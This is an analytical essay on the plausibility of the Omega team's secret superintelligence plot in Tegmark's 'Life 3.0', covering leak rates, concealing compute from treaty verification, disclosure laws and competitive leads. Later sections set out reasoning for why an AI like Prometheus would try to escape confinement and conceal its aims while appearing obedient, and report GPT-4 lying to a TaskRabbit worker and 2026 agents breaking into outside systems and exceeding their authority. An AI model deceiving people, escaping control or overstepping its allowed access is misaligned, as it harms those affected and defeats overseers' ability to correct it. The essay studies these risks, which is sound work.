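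The philosopher M Dentith, whom Hagen cites, noticed that the people who exposed the three scandals were not conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, reported misconduct in the FBI laboratory but had taken no part in it. A curious colleague outside the team may therefore be a greater threat to the Omegas' secrecy than the team's own members, and the formula does not count such colleagues.

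The formula was also mathematically wrong for cases where the number of insiders changes over time, as *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, showed. In some of Grimes's curves, the probability that the secret had already been exposed fell as conspirators died. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the formula with a more general one. The results for a constant number of insiders, including those in the table, did not change.

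Even when the number of people who know the secret stays constant, the formula gives strange results for very large groups, though this hardly affects a team of fifty. The yearly rate cannot exceed 1, so the probability of exposure in the first year cannot exceed 1 − 1/e, or 63%, even if everyone on Earth knows the secret.

The model may also fit AI companies badly because it treats leaks as independent events, while a quarrel can turn many insiders against their leaders at once. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and within days more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. During the same crisis, Reuters reported that staff had written to the board about a secret project called Q*. About ten months later OpenAI released o1, which came out of this line of work. The leak revealed little about how the system worked, but competitors learned from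 it that there was something to look for.

AI researchers can also take their knowledge to a competitor for higher pay, which NSA employees cannot lawfully do. But money can also keep people quiet. Under the exit agreements OpenAI used until May 2024, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. The Omegas have a far larger fortune to share, and most of them believe in the plan. There are too few cases to tell whether p for an AI team would be nearer 4 or 4,000 in a million.

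### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which Tegmark refers to in the story, was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and it is a famous example of a large project that stayed secret. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found that it employed 125,310 people at its peak and estimated that about 485,000 had worked on it by August 1945. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, about 20% of construction workers left each month, knowing whatever they had seen there.

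Most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know what they were making, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. In this respect the project resembles the Omegas' businesses. The public did not learn about the atomic bomb until the United States dropped one on Hiroshima.

Parts of the secret came out long before that. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) cites the Manhattan Project's official history, which records more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorised people and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943 several clergymen in the American South preached about the destructive energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college.

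If about 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at any time and its 1,500 leaks happened over two years, the rate was 0.75% per person a year. That is more than 1,800 times Grimes's low estimate, but the two rates measure different things, since Grimes counted only leaks that expose a whole secret. At the Manhattan Project's rate, fifty Omegas would leak something about twice in five years. The Manhattan Project survived hundreds of smaller leaks because the people who heard them did not understand them or did not care.

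The worst press leak of the Manhattan Project appeared in the *Cleveland Press* in March 1944. A reporter who had been on holiday in New Mexico described a guarded city called Los Alamos, gave its population as 5,000 to 6,000 and named J. Robert Oppenheimer as its scientific head. He also repeated a rumour about a ray that could stop aircraft engines. Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, says that Leslie Groves, the general in charge, blocked further coverage and considered having the reporter drafted, until he learned that the man was in his sixties. Germany and Japan do not seem to have followed up the story, and Wellerstein thinks this was largely luck. History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* cites his view that the bomb project was something of an "open secret" in Washington.

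The Manhattan Project failed to keep its secret from the Soviet Union. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Department of Energy history, says that Soviet intelligence first heard of British and American plans in September 1941, almost a year before the army set up the project. In April 1942 the physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to Stalin because he found it suspicious that British and American scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

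Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass spied at Los Alamos without knowing about one another. They helped the Soviet Union get a bomb at least 12 to 18 months sooner. *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021) reports that historians did not confirm until 2019 that Oscar Seborer had also spied there during the war.

About four of the two thousand staff at Los Alamos were spies, or one in 500. If the Omegas were no more reliable, a team of fifty would have about a 10% chance of including one. The Omegas are more carefully chosen, but like them, most of the atomic spies were idealists, who volunteered because they thought no single country should have the bomb or because they believed in communism. An Omega who came to think that no private team should rule the world would have a similar motive.

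The Omegas also lack the help that Groves had. Newspapers followed government censorship rules, workers wanted to win the war, and the FBI investigated suspects. When Senator Harry Truman's committee began asking about the spending at Hanford in 1943, the Secretary of War asked him to stop, and he did. The Omegas cannot ask a senator to drop an inquiry without giving a reason, at least until they control some senators and a large part of the press.

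Flerov's method would not work well against them either, because a corporate team that publishes nothing would no longer stand out. Leading AI companies have published less and less about their methods, and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 did not even give the model's size.

### Hiding the computers

A secret AI project has to hide its machines as well as its people. On the first Friday, Prometheus runs in a single room. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, uses 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. If cooling and other equipment double that, a room with 1,000 H100s needs 1.4 megawatts (MW). A technology company with its own computer room can use that much without raising suspicion.

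In September 2026 Epoch AI put Colossus 2, one of the largest AI sites, at about 946 MW, almost 700 times the power of the room. Elon Musk's company xAI built the data centre in Memphis. If Prometheus needed as much computing as today's leading models, the Omegas could not have hidden it behind one locked door. The story's first weekend is plausible only if better algorithms can make up for that difference.

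Researchers have studied how governments could find hidden data centres, mainly to help enforce possible treaties on AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that sites with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips are still mostly detectable, chiefly from satellite images that show their cooling equipment, but smaller sites become very hard to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 AI chips if it could get them.

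| Site | Approximate power | Chance of hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 1.4 MW | Good, in an ordinary company building |
| 5,000 H100s | 7 MW | Good for a state that already has the chips |
| 10,000 H100s | 14 MW | Poor, because satellites can usually pick it out |
| 100,000 H100s | 140 MW | Possible only with elaborate concealment |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | None |

The power figures in the first four rows again assume that a site uses twice as much power as its chips alone, because of cooling and other equipment. These limits also shift as hardware improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the growth in computing per watt as about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, work that requires 14 MW would require only about 1.3 MW five years later.

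Larger sites are harder to disguise. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that someone could hide the equivalent of 100,000 H100s underwater, but only under demanding conditions. Satellites could probably spot the construction, and later repairs might reveal the site. It would be easier to hide the site in an ordinary-looking industrial building, where trucks can deliver equipment and staff can come and go unnoticed.

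After their film company takes off, the Omegas openly build huge data centres around the world, so a satellite image would match what the owner claims is there. According to Nautilus, they promote the sites to local people as "green" because they run largely on solar power, and apparently unconnected shell companies own them. The staff believe they are running a commercial cloud service whose sales team works elsewhere.

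Solar power would make the sites easier to see. A 14 MW data centre that ran day and night on solar power alone would need batteries and about 56 MW of panels, assuming the panels averaged a quarter of their maximum output. The panels would cover more than a square kilometre, but many solar farms are this size, so they would be more likely to attract visitors than to raise suspicion.

Chip sales are a better clue, because Tegmark's data centres use standard hardware that has to come from a supplier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even secret government programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels. An order for 100,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion, a month's revenue for the film company at the rate it reached after three months. The supplier would want to know which new cloud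 company could spend that much.

The order would still be small compared with the market. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch had located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though most of the others are probably in ordinary use at sites Epoch had not catalogued. Another 100,000 chips would add 0.5% to the total, and the Omegas could split the order among several shell companies. Within two years they design their own hardware. Chip sellers' records would then no longer show what the Omegas have, though any outside manufacturer would know about the chips it made for them.

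*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite images with inspections, equipment suppliers' records and whistleblower programmes. Whistleblowers can be useful even at small sites. A technician in the Omegas' data centres might notice that a cloud service with thousands of expensive machines never receives a customer complaint. The team could rent out some capacity to real customers, but would then have to keep those customers away from the machines that run Prometheus.

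### What AI companies keep private

Real AI companies regularly use systems that are not available to the public. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for about seven months few people outside the company knew what it could do. In 2026 Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview in its own work but did not make it generally available. METR tested an early version of the model in March and added the result to its public chart only in May.

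Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, examined this practice in a 2025 report, *AI Behind Closed Doors*. The report uses the term "internal deployment" for a developer's use of an AI system in its own work, whether or not the developer ever releases it. It warns that a company could use its best systems to speed up its own research while outsiders saw only older products, and so gain a great deal of power before governments or the public noticed. The Omegas gain their power through internal deployment alone, since they never release Prometheus.

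A laboratory's accidents can also stay hidden for weeks or months, sometimes even from the laboratory itself. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests that dated back to April. In another case that month, an outside company announced that someone had attacked its systems, and OpenAI found several days later that its own AI agents had probably done it. Outsiders may be the first to notice when an AI system affects the rest of the world.

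Hiding a model for seven months is much easier than hiding it for a decade, and AI companies usually want people to know what they have achieved because they need investors, customers and recruits. OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts under its own name, even though it had not released the model behind them. The Omegas don't need publicity after the first weekend. Their income comes from films and batteries, and they can give other people the credit. Their financial independence removes one of the main reasons why secrets about AI come out.

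### Disclosure and whistleblower laws

When Tegmark published the story, no law required a company to tell anyone that it had built a very capable AI. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers who train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later modifications. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates, have extra duties. They must:

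- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks
- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks they have found in using their models internally
- give certain employees an anonymous way to raise concerns

All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If an employee responsible for handling such risks reports a serious danger to the authorities, the developer may not punish them for it.

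Prometheus might fall below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. An H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 1,000 of them would take about eight years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 would take over nine months. If better algorithms made the system superintelligent in a weekend, the law would not cover it at the most important time.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and only if the model helps to make weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The definition includes the risk of Prometheus escaping, so the Omegas ought to report that risk once the law applied to them, but it excludes a plan to buy news channels and win elections. The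 film company earns enough to pay the maximum fine of $1 million per violation in about 15 minutes.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. The act itself does not protect whistleblowers, so employees would have to rely on New York's general labour law.

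The European Union sets a lower threshold. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks if training a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 operations, and must report serious incidents. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform that many operations in about a month. The EU's rules against punishing whistleblowers have covered breaches of the Act since August 2026. But the duties to notify and report apply to models on the European market, and the Act exempts research before a model's release. The Omegas could argue that they never put Prometheus on the market. A regulator could answer that they use it to make films and courses for European customers, which may be enough to bring it under the Act.

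All these laws depend mainly on developers reporting themselves. A company that wants a good reputation has reason to comply, but the Omegas are already lying about who they are. Their main danger is an employee who goes to the authorities, but almost everyone who knows enough to do so has joined the plot.

In one scenario in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), worried employees at an AI company do not know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues propose a hotline with AI experts, regular government interviews with staff, and auditors who work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear power stations. An auditor with access to the locked room would be a serious problem for the Omegas. But governments would probably send auditors to the best-known AI developers first, and the Omegas' employer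 is known for narrow AI.

### Exposure or seizure

Mathias Sundin, a Swedish technology writer and former member of parliament, rejects the story's premise of secrecy, arguing that people develop real AI in the open and that someone would expose the Omegas. He has a strong case where the work involves many people, because researchers change jobs, investors ask questions, and companies depend on chips and ideas from elsewhere. A project that needed ten thousand specialists and a gigawatt of power could not be kept secret.

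Sundin's argument is weaker against a small team inside a known company. Outsiders know that the Omegas exist and work on general AI, but not that they have succeeded. Leading companies have hidden this kind of success for months, and the Omegas' AI far surpasses human abilities in days. Sundin would be right about the later stages if the businesses grew as Tegmark describes, because thousands of outsiders would have good reasons to investigate.

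Exposure would not necessarily stop the plan. Hagen points out that a conspiracy can succeed if it stays secret until it reaches its goal, and that confessions often fail to convince people. After two years the team owns the most trusted news channels in the world. A former employee with a hard-to-believe story would have trouble getting people to listen, especially since Prometheus could find mistakes in it within seconds.

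Tegmark grants in *Life 3.0* that state surveillance would probably notice the project, and that government agents might seize the AI for themselves. His Omegas fear this more than publicity. An intelligence service could act on what it found without convincing the public, and a government that learned the secret would also have good reason to keep it.

The software would also be much easier to steal than an atomic bomb. Fuchs could pass on designs, but the Soviet Union still needed reactors, plutonium and several years of work. If Prometheus had a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned) and each took up one byte, it would fit on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive. Keeping the machine offline would not stop a guard or an Omega from carrying out a copy, and a state with enough computers could start using it the same day.

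A democratic government might hesitate to take over a private company by force. In April 1952 President Truman seized the American steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The steel companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to seize them. The Omegas could get the same protection only by telling a judge what the government had taken.

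## Whether the team could keep its lead and its control of the AI

Even if a court returned Prometheus to the Omegas, it could not stop another company from building an equally good AI. Tegmark raises this problem in chapter 4 of *Life 3.0*. The prelude and the darker scenarios that follow it all involve a fast takeoff and a unipolar outcome. The fast takeoff helps cause the unipolar outcome because it leaves rivals no time to copy the technology. Tegmark notes that respected researchers disagree about whether either is likely, and concludes that nobody knows yet.

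### What the monopoly is worth

The Omegas earn so much because nobody else can make what they sell. Tegmark writes that if other companies had software that could do Mechanical Turk tasks, competition would drive prices down to "almost nothing", and no company would make the profits that bring the Omegas to power. He says the same about their other ways of making quick money.

The Omegas had been getting two dollars for each dollar they spent on computing. A rival with the same software could charge $1.90 and still nearly double its money, so the Omegas would have to lower their price. At $1.05, they would need almost five days to double their money instead of eight hours. That return would still be huge by normal standards, so new sellers would keep arriving and the price would keep falling.

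Tegmark's argument is weaker for films than for transcription. One accurate transcription is as good as another, but a viewer who wants the next episode of a series can't get it from a different studio. Netflix and Disney have competed for years, and both still charge for their programmes. A second Prometheus would probably cut the Omegas' film income severely but not end it.

### How long leads last

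GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The longest lead among them was 98 days, and half of them led for about seven weeks or less.

These figures understate how long companies led, because the model that took first place often came from the company that already held it. In a later edition of Epoch AI's data, first place passed from one company to another only nine times by June 2026. OpenAI held it for 216 days in 2025 and for another 180 days from that December, each time with a series of models.

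The time competitors took to match a leading model is a better guide to the Omegas' prospects. The table shows this time for some of OpenAI's models, calculated from the same edition of the data.

| Leading model | Release | First model from another company to match its score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 days |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 days |
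| o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 96 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 days |

A typical gap is three to four months, and some of the longer gaps depend on tiny differences in score. For example, xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3 after 84 days. Epoch also revises its scores, and Claude Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro in only one of the index's two editions. The index covers released models, so it could understate the lead of a company that has a better system in private.

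Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are not far behind the best closed models. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had been about four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025. Epoch AI puts the average difference at 8 points. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that difference would be nearly seven months of progress. The gap may be larger in particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026.

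The top position has continued to move between companies. Globaia, which publishes charts based on Epoch's data, counts 12 such changes since GPT-4 and gives a record score of 174.

### A rival three months behind

With a lead of seven weeks, the Omegas could easily finish Prometheus's first redesigns, which take a weekend, before anyone else began. But they need three months to build a large film company and two years to reach the persuasion phase, and no company in Epoch's data kept a lead for even one year.

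Suppose that a rival starts an equally good AI three months after the Omegas, and that it improves just as quickly.

| Step in the plan | The Omegas' position when the rival starts | What the rival changes |
|---|---|---|
| First redesigns | Finished | The rival's AI reaches the level of version 10.0 in a day |
| Mechanical Turk | Finished | Prices collapse, but the Omegas no longer need the money |
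| Films | About $2.5 billion in total revenue | Equally good series compete for viewers, and prices fall |
| Inventions | The first products are in development | Both companies make similar discoveries |
| Trusted news channels | Up to nine months away | Both companies can build channels or bid for existing ones |
| Persuasion and elections | About 21 months away | Each company can answer the other's campaigns |
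| Humanitarian Alliance | Years away | The Omegas lose the monopoly profits that would pay for it |

Only the first two steps would still work as described. The film company would probably survive as a business, and its early income would pay for computers and staff. However, it could no longer expect to grow large enough to pay for a world government.

Patents are the main way to turn a short lead into a long one. Patent offices normally favour whoever files first. If the Omegas applied for a battery patent the day before their rival did, they could keep the rival from selling the same design until the patent expired, up to 20 years after the filing date. In 1876 Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day, and Bell got the patent. But a rival with its own Prometheus could look for a design that the patent did not cover.

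The rival would also find it easier to work out what the Omegas were hiding, because its staff would know what such a machine could do. They could probably explain how a studio made films with no visible animators. They might then expose the Omegas, or keep quiet and propose sharing the market.

Even a one-year lead, which OpenAI nearly had with GPT-4, would only let the Omegas open their news channels and win some trust. They would not yet have started persuading anyone. An open-weight release would hurt the Omegas more than a single rival would, because governments, newspapers and thousands of companies could run a similar AI, and the Omegas could not make a deal with all of them.

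### How a small lead could grow

How far ahead a three-month lead puts a team depends on how fast software improves. If software doubles in quality every seven and a half months, roughly the recent pace, the leader's software is about 1.3 times as good. If it doubles every week, the leader is 13 doublings ahead, and its software is about 8,000 times as good. If each doubling takes less time than the last, as can happen in the feedback model, the ratio keeps growing even if the lead stays at three months.

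Forethought expects that AI able to replace human researchers could compress decades of progress into years or months. If 30 years of progress took one year, a three-month lead would equal seven and a half years of ordinary research. A company with technology seven years ahead of its competitors' would have a great advantage, at least in fields where it did not have to wait for factories or clinical trials.

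The ratio stops growing when the leader reaches a limit. If Prometheus made nearly all the improvements possible on its computers in the first month, a rival with similar computers would catch up a few months later. The Omegas would then need better hardware to stay ahead, and building it takes them two years in the story.

A rival might also have far more computing power from the start. In chapter 4, Tegmark explains that the Omegas had a "hardware overhang": they had so much computing power relative to their poor early software that Prometheus could double in quality many times through software alone. But other companies have hardware too, and the Colossus 2 data center uses almost 700 times as much power as a room with 1,000 AI chips. If computing power can make up for weaker software, a factor of 700 is worth about nine and a half doublings. At one doubling a week, that would cut the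 Omegas' three-month lead to about three and a half weeks.

Secrecy could make a lead longer than those in Epoch's data, because the companies there sell access to their models, which competitors can test to learn what is possible. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and hid its full reasoning from users. About four months later (130 days), the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with a description of its own method, and Epoch AI gives R1 the higher score. Hiding the details gained OpenAI that much time at most. The Omegas hide more, since nobody outside the team knows there is a method to look for, but they cannot stop another laboratory from finding it independently.

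### One winner or many

Nick Bostrom's case for a single winner depends on AI taking over the work of improving itself. In Tegmark's summary, the pace of progress depends on "optimization power", the amount of good work that goes into improving an AI, and "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it further. Once an AI surpasses human researchers, it does most of this work. Its improvements then add to its owner's research effort but not to anyone else's, so the leader can pull away unless recalcitrance rises too quickly. Bostrom thought recalcitrance could rise or fall at that point.

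Robin Hanson expects advances to come from many firms that use one another's tools and ideas. His piece "Fund UberTool?", which opens the published collection of his debate with Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes an imaginary company that, much like the Omegas, uses its tools to improve one another and keeps them to itself until it can take over whole industries. Hanson compares this company with Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which developed the computer mouse in the 1960s and used its own inventions to make better ones. Engelbart's ideas spread through the computer industry, but his laboratory never left the rest of the industry behind.

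In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, Hanson makes the same objection to the Omegas. He writes that technology has usually advanced gradually and that teams have usually had only modest leads. A team that found a fast enough way to grow could stay ahead, but we can't infer from this how likely anyone is to find one.

He also doubts that a computer could first become more generally intelligent and then quickly learn any particular skill. People mostly learn specific skills and are bad at transferring them. For example, students struggle to apply what they learned in a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later. The closest precedent he can find for a sudden gain in general ability is the human capacity to talk, reason and copy others, and even that took roughly a million years to make humans dominant.

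AI has since turned out more general than this argument suggests. One basic method of training on large amounts of text has produced models that translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems. Hanson was right that such models would need vast amounts of data and hardware. But a general method does not have to belong to one company, and every leading developer now uses this method.

Lead times up to mid-2026 also support Hanson's view. Competitors took almost a year to match GPT-4 but less than two months to match GPT-5.5 Pro, although AI was doing more and more of the research by then. This does not refute Bostrom, because his argument concerns AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and developers had probably not reached that stage.

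In Tegmark's example of how such a stage might start, the first human-level AI costs $1 million for each hour of work. Human programmers would be much cheaper, so nobody would use it to improve itself. People would gradually cut the cost to $1 an hour, and the intelligence explosion would begin once the AI was much cheaper than they were. Even if the cost fell tenfold every year, this millionfold reduction would take six years, and competitors selling similar systems would be making the same reductions. The Omegas avoid this long period only because Tegmark starts the story at the end of it.

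Several powerful AIs might not remain separate. In passages that Hanson quotes, Tegmark asks why a balance between them should last for millennia, and suggests that whoever believed they had the best AI might be tempted to strike first. Hanson answers that related systems have not usually merged into one.

Physics also makes complete central control difficult. A message takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Earth and return. Tegmark calculates that for a computer performing a billion operations a second, this delay is like four months for a person. An AI spread over the planet would have to leave many decisions to its local parts, and would need some way to keep them working towards the same goal.

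### Why Prometheus might seek freedom

The Omegas could beat every rival and still lose control of Prometheus. The AI causes them no trouble in the prelude, and in Nautilus they regard it as "the perfect oracle". In chapter 4, Tegmark reconsiders the story from the AI's position and concludes that it would "probably attempt to break out". He also calls its escape "highly likely" because he finds serious flaws in the team's security.

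Tegmark supposes that the Omegas have given Prometheus the goal of helping humanity flourish as fast as possible. As Prometheus becomes superintelligent, it forms an accurate picture of the world and its own place in it. It can then work out that the Omegas are delaying the goal, because they approve only what they understand and take years over a plan that it could complete much sooner. The delay also gives other people more time to stop the plan. Prometheus would therefore serve its goal better if it were free. This argument does not require it to be conscious or to hate the Omegas.

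Tegmark illustrates this with a disease that kills everyone over the age of five except you. A group of kindergartners locks you in a cell and asks you to help humanity flourish. They will not let you out to show them how to grow food, because they fear you would not come back. You could write instructions, but first you would have to teach them to read. Because you care about the children, you would probably try to get out.

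Prometheus could pursue its goal even against the wishes of the team that gave it that goal. Tegmark compares this to birth control. Humans evolved a desire for sex because it leads to reproduction, but many people who understand this still follow the desire while choosing not to have children.

Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that freedom and resources are useful for almost any large goal. A machine built to cure cancer, prove theorems or make money can do more if it has more computers and nobody can switch it off. A designer therefore cannot remove the problem just by choosing a kinder goal.

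Even if freedom would help Prometheus achieve its goal, trying to escape might not be worth the risk. Suppose Prometheus could achieve 100% of its goal if it were free and 60% if it stayed confined, but nothing if it tried to escape and the Omegas shut it down. An attempt would make sense only if its chance of success were above 60%. Otherwise, Prometheus would do better to keep giving good answers. The Omegas therefore couldn't tell from years of obedience whether Prometheus shared their aims or had only judged its chance of escape to be too low.

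The argument is strongest for goals that are large, urgent and open-ended, like the one Tegmark chose. An AI whose only aim was to answer the current question accurately would gain much less from years of freedom, though more computing power might still improve its answer. The AI's goal could also include staying under human direction, so that escape would count as failure. But the Omegas would have to specify that goal correctly and be sure it survived every redesign. Elsewhere in the book, in a passage Hanson quotes, Tegmark says nobody yet knows how to build a self-improving AI that is certain to keep its original goals, or whether that is possible.

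### Why a machine would want anything

A 2018 article in Mind Matters objected that Tegmark does not try to explain why Prometheus "actually wants anything". It argued that a very powerful computing tool need not have a plan, and compared the missing explanation to magic in a fairy tale.

This criticism is fair to the prelude, which mentions the machine's goals only briefly, but less fair to the book, because Tegmark says in chapter 4 that the Omegas programmed the goals. His argument also requires the machine to "want" things only in the sense that it reliably chooses actions that further a goal. A chess program does this, and beats its opponents, without any desire to win. In 2026, AI agents at leading laboratories exceeded the authority their developers had given them, so a system can overstep its limits whether or not it wants anything in the human sense.

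Part of the objection remains, because Tegmark does not explain how Prometheus's initial training to program AI would give it a single goal that it pursues for years across films, factories and elections. It might instead handle each request separately, as a chess program handles each game, and have no lasting reason to escape.

The Omegas' own plan makes this less likely. In its first week, Prometheus draws up a detailed strategy for growth, which it keeps revising as data arrive. Doing this requires keeping track of a distant aim and choosing actions that bring it closer. Prometheus might still have this aim only as part of its assigned task, but the Omegas could not safely assume so, because they do not understand how Prometheus works.

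### Caution costs time

Delay is the only drawback of the Omegas' precautions against the AI escaping, unless they have a rival. If a rival is three months behind, every week of checking reduces their lead, and the rival could pass them by being less careful.

In Tegmark's version in which Prometheus escapes, it takes over faster than the Omegas do, even though it begins without money, its own supercomputer or human helpers. It saves time that the team gives up, by selling the games the Omegas had rejected and building robots without waiting for people to understand them. The outcome is still unipolar, but Prometheus is in charge instead of the Omegas.

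Tegmark also considers a version in which the Omegas free Prometheus deliberately, because they are confident that its goals match theirs and will continue to match as it improves. In chapter 5 he describes one possible result, a "benevolent dictator" that ends poverty and disease, watches everyone and punishes anyone who breaks its rules. Those rules ban the creation of a rival superintelligence, so its lead would be permanent. Most people in that world approve of this. But if the Omegas had misjudged the machine's goals, they could not take back control.

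## How readers have used the story

Most of the first reviewers of *Life 3.0* said little about the Omegas. They had a whole book on the future of AI to cover and moved quickly to jobs, weapons and the fate of the cosmos. Later readers have imagined real companies in the team's place, written about the story for university classes and compared it with newer tales of AI takeover.

### Reviewers in 2017 and 2018

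Leonardo Impett retold the plot in his 2018 review of Tegmark's book for New Left Review and called it an "Asimov-esque tale". He complained that Tegmark showed no interest in the practical difficulties of building a superintelligent machine. He also found more in the book about the Milky Way than about how machine learning works, let alone its role in global capitalism.

Both criticisms apply to the story. Tegmark begins on the morning the Omegas start a nearly finished Prometheus, so he never has to explain how they built it. The first people to lose work to Prometheus are the poorly paid workers on Mechanical Turk, and Tegmark doesn't mention what happens to them.

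Impett also doubted that a machine could learn about the world from stored data. Tegmark reasons that any universal computer can run the same computation, so intelligence does not need a body. Impett replied that the two ideas are unrelated. A computer might be able to run any program and still be unable to learn much from Wikipedia and Twitter without touching anything. Since then, models trained largely on text have learned to write programs and prove theorems, which is more than this objection suggested they could. The objection is stronger for robots, which have to handle real objects. In the story, human engineers do the physical work for Prometheus.

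The historian Yuval Noah Harari did not discuss the Omegas in his Guardian review, which Gulf News republished as *We are ignoring the AI apocalypse*. He worried more about "rather crude and dumb AI" that could predict people's feelings and manipulate their desires long before anyone built a superintelligence. The result, he wrote, might be "apocalypse by shopping". He thought elections and free markets would become obsolete once an algorithm knew people better than they knew themselves.

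If Harari is right, a company could do much of what the Omegas do with their news channels without an AI as capable as Prometheus. Experiments partly support his argument. They show that ordinary AI models can change political opinions, but that giving the models detailed information about the person adds little to their effect, at least within one conversation.

In *When Machines Run Amok*, a review for the Wall Street Journal, Frank Rose (2017) objected that Tegmark neither refutes nor defends most of his possible futures, which makes the whole exercise "seem divorced from reality". He was referring to the dozen or so societies sketched later in the book, such as one ruled by a "protector god". The Omega story, which is the book's prelude, is easier to argue with because it gives prices, revenues and dates.

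Other reviewers were kinder. The science journalist Dan Falk, in Undark's *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia*, didn't discuss the Omegas but found the book more grounded than Tegmark's earlier one about multiple universes. He mentioned positive reviews in Science and Nature. The Nature review, *Artificial intelligence* (Russell, 2017), was by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. Praise for the book is weak evidence that the plot is plausible, since a reviewer can admire the chapters on work or consciousness and still think the takeover impossible.

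### Real companies in the Omegas' place

*AGI achieved internally* (2023), by the AI commentator Alan D. Thompson, is an annotated copy of the story in which the reader can replace the Omegas with OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their AI, Prometheus, then becomes GPT-7 or Gemini 5. Thompson had GPT-4 write the small program that swaps the names and left the resulting grammatical slips in place. His title repeats a phrase that Sam Altman had posted on Reddit as a joke a few weeks earlier.

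Google fits the plot better than OpenAI. Most of Google earns money from advertising and other services while DeepMind pursues general AI, much as the Omegas' colleagues pay for the team's research. OpenAI has no larger business that could hide such a project. But replacing the Omegas with either company weakens the cover story, because both are widely known to be trying to build general AI and would be the first suspects if a mysterious film studio appeared today.

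Thompson also cut several passages, including those on the persuasion sequences and the seven slogans. He kept the paragraph explaining that slogans 2 to 6 weaken the state, though his readers never see the slogans. The remaining text is mostly about a company that gets rich and wins trust, and it doesn't make clear how the company comes to govern.

His notes link moments in the story to events up to October 2023. Three years later, some of these parallels look stronger than others.

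**Online work.** Beside the Mechanical Turk scheme, Thompson notes that testers of GPT-4 had used TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and claimed to have poor eyesight when the worker asked whether it was a robot. This is a good precedent for an AI posing as a person, but not for one earning a living, since GPT-4 was the customer. Thompson also links to a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to test whether an AI can make $1 million. AI agents have since become much better at freelance projects, but they still fail at most of them, and building a business alone is harder.

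**Films.** Thompson points to AI-made episodes of *The Flintstones* and *South Park* from 2023, which were research demonstrations based on famous characters created by people. The parallel with the Omega team's AI-made films is much closer now that Chinese producers make most of their micro-dramas with AI, though they still rely on people to choose and shape the stories.

**Confinement.** The Omegas never connect Prometheus to the internet. Thompson observed that GPT-4 and other models already had web access and that "agents" were becoming more common. The trend continued, and by 2026 AI companies were running large numbers of agents, some of which had broken into other organisations' systems. The Omegas' caution now looks unusual for an AI developer.

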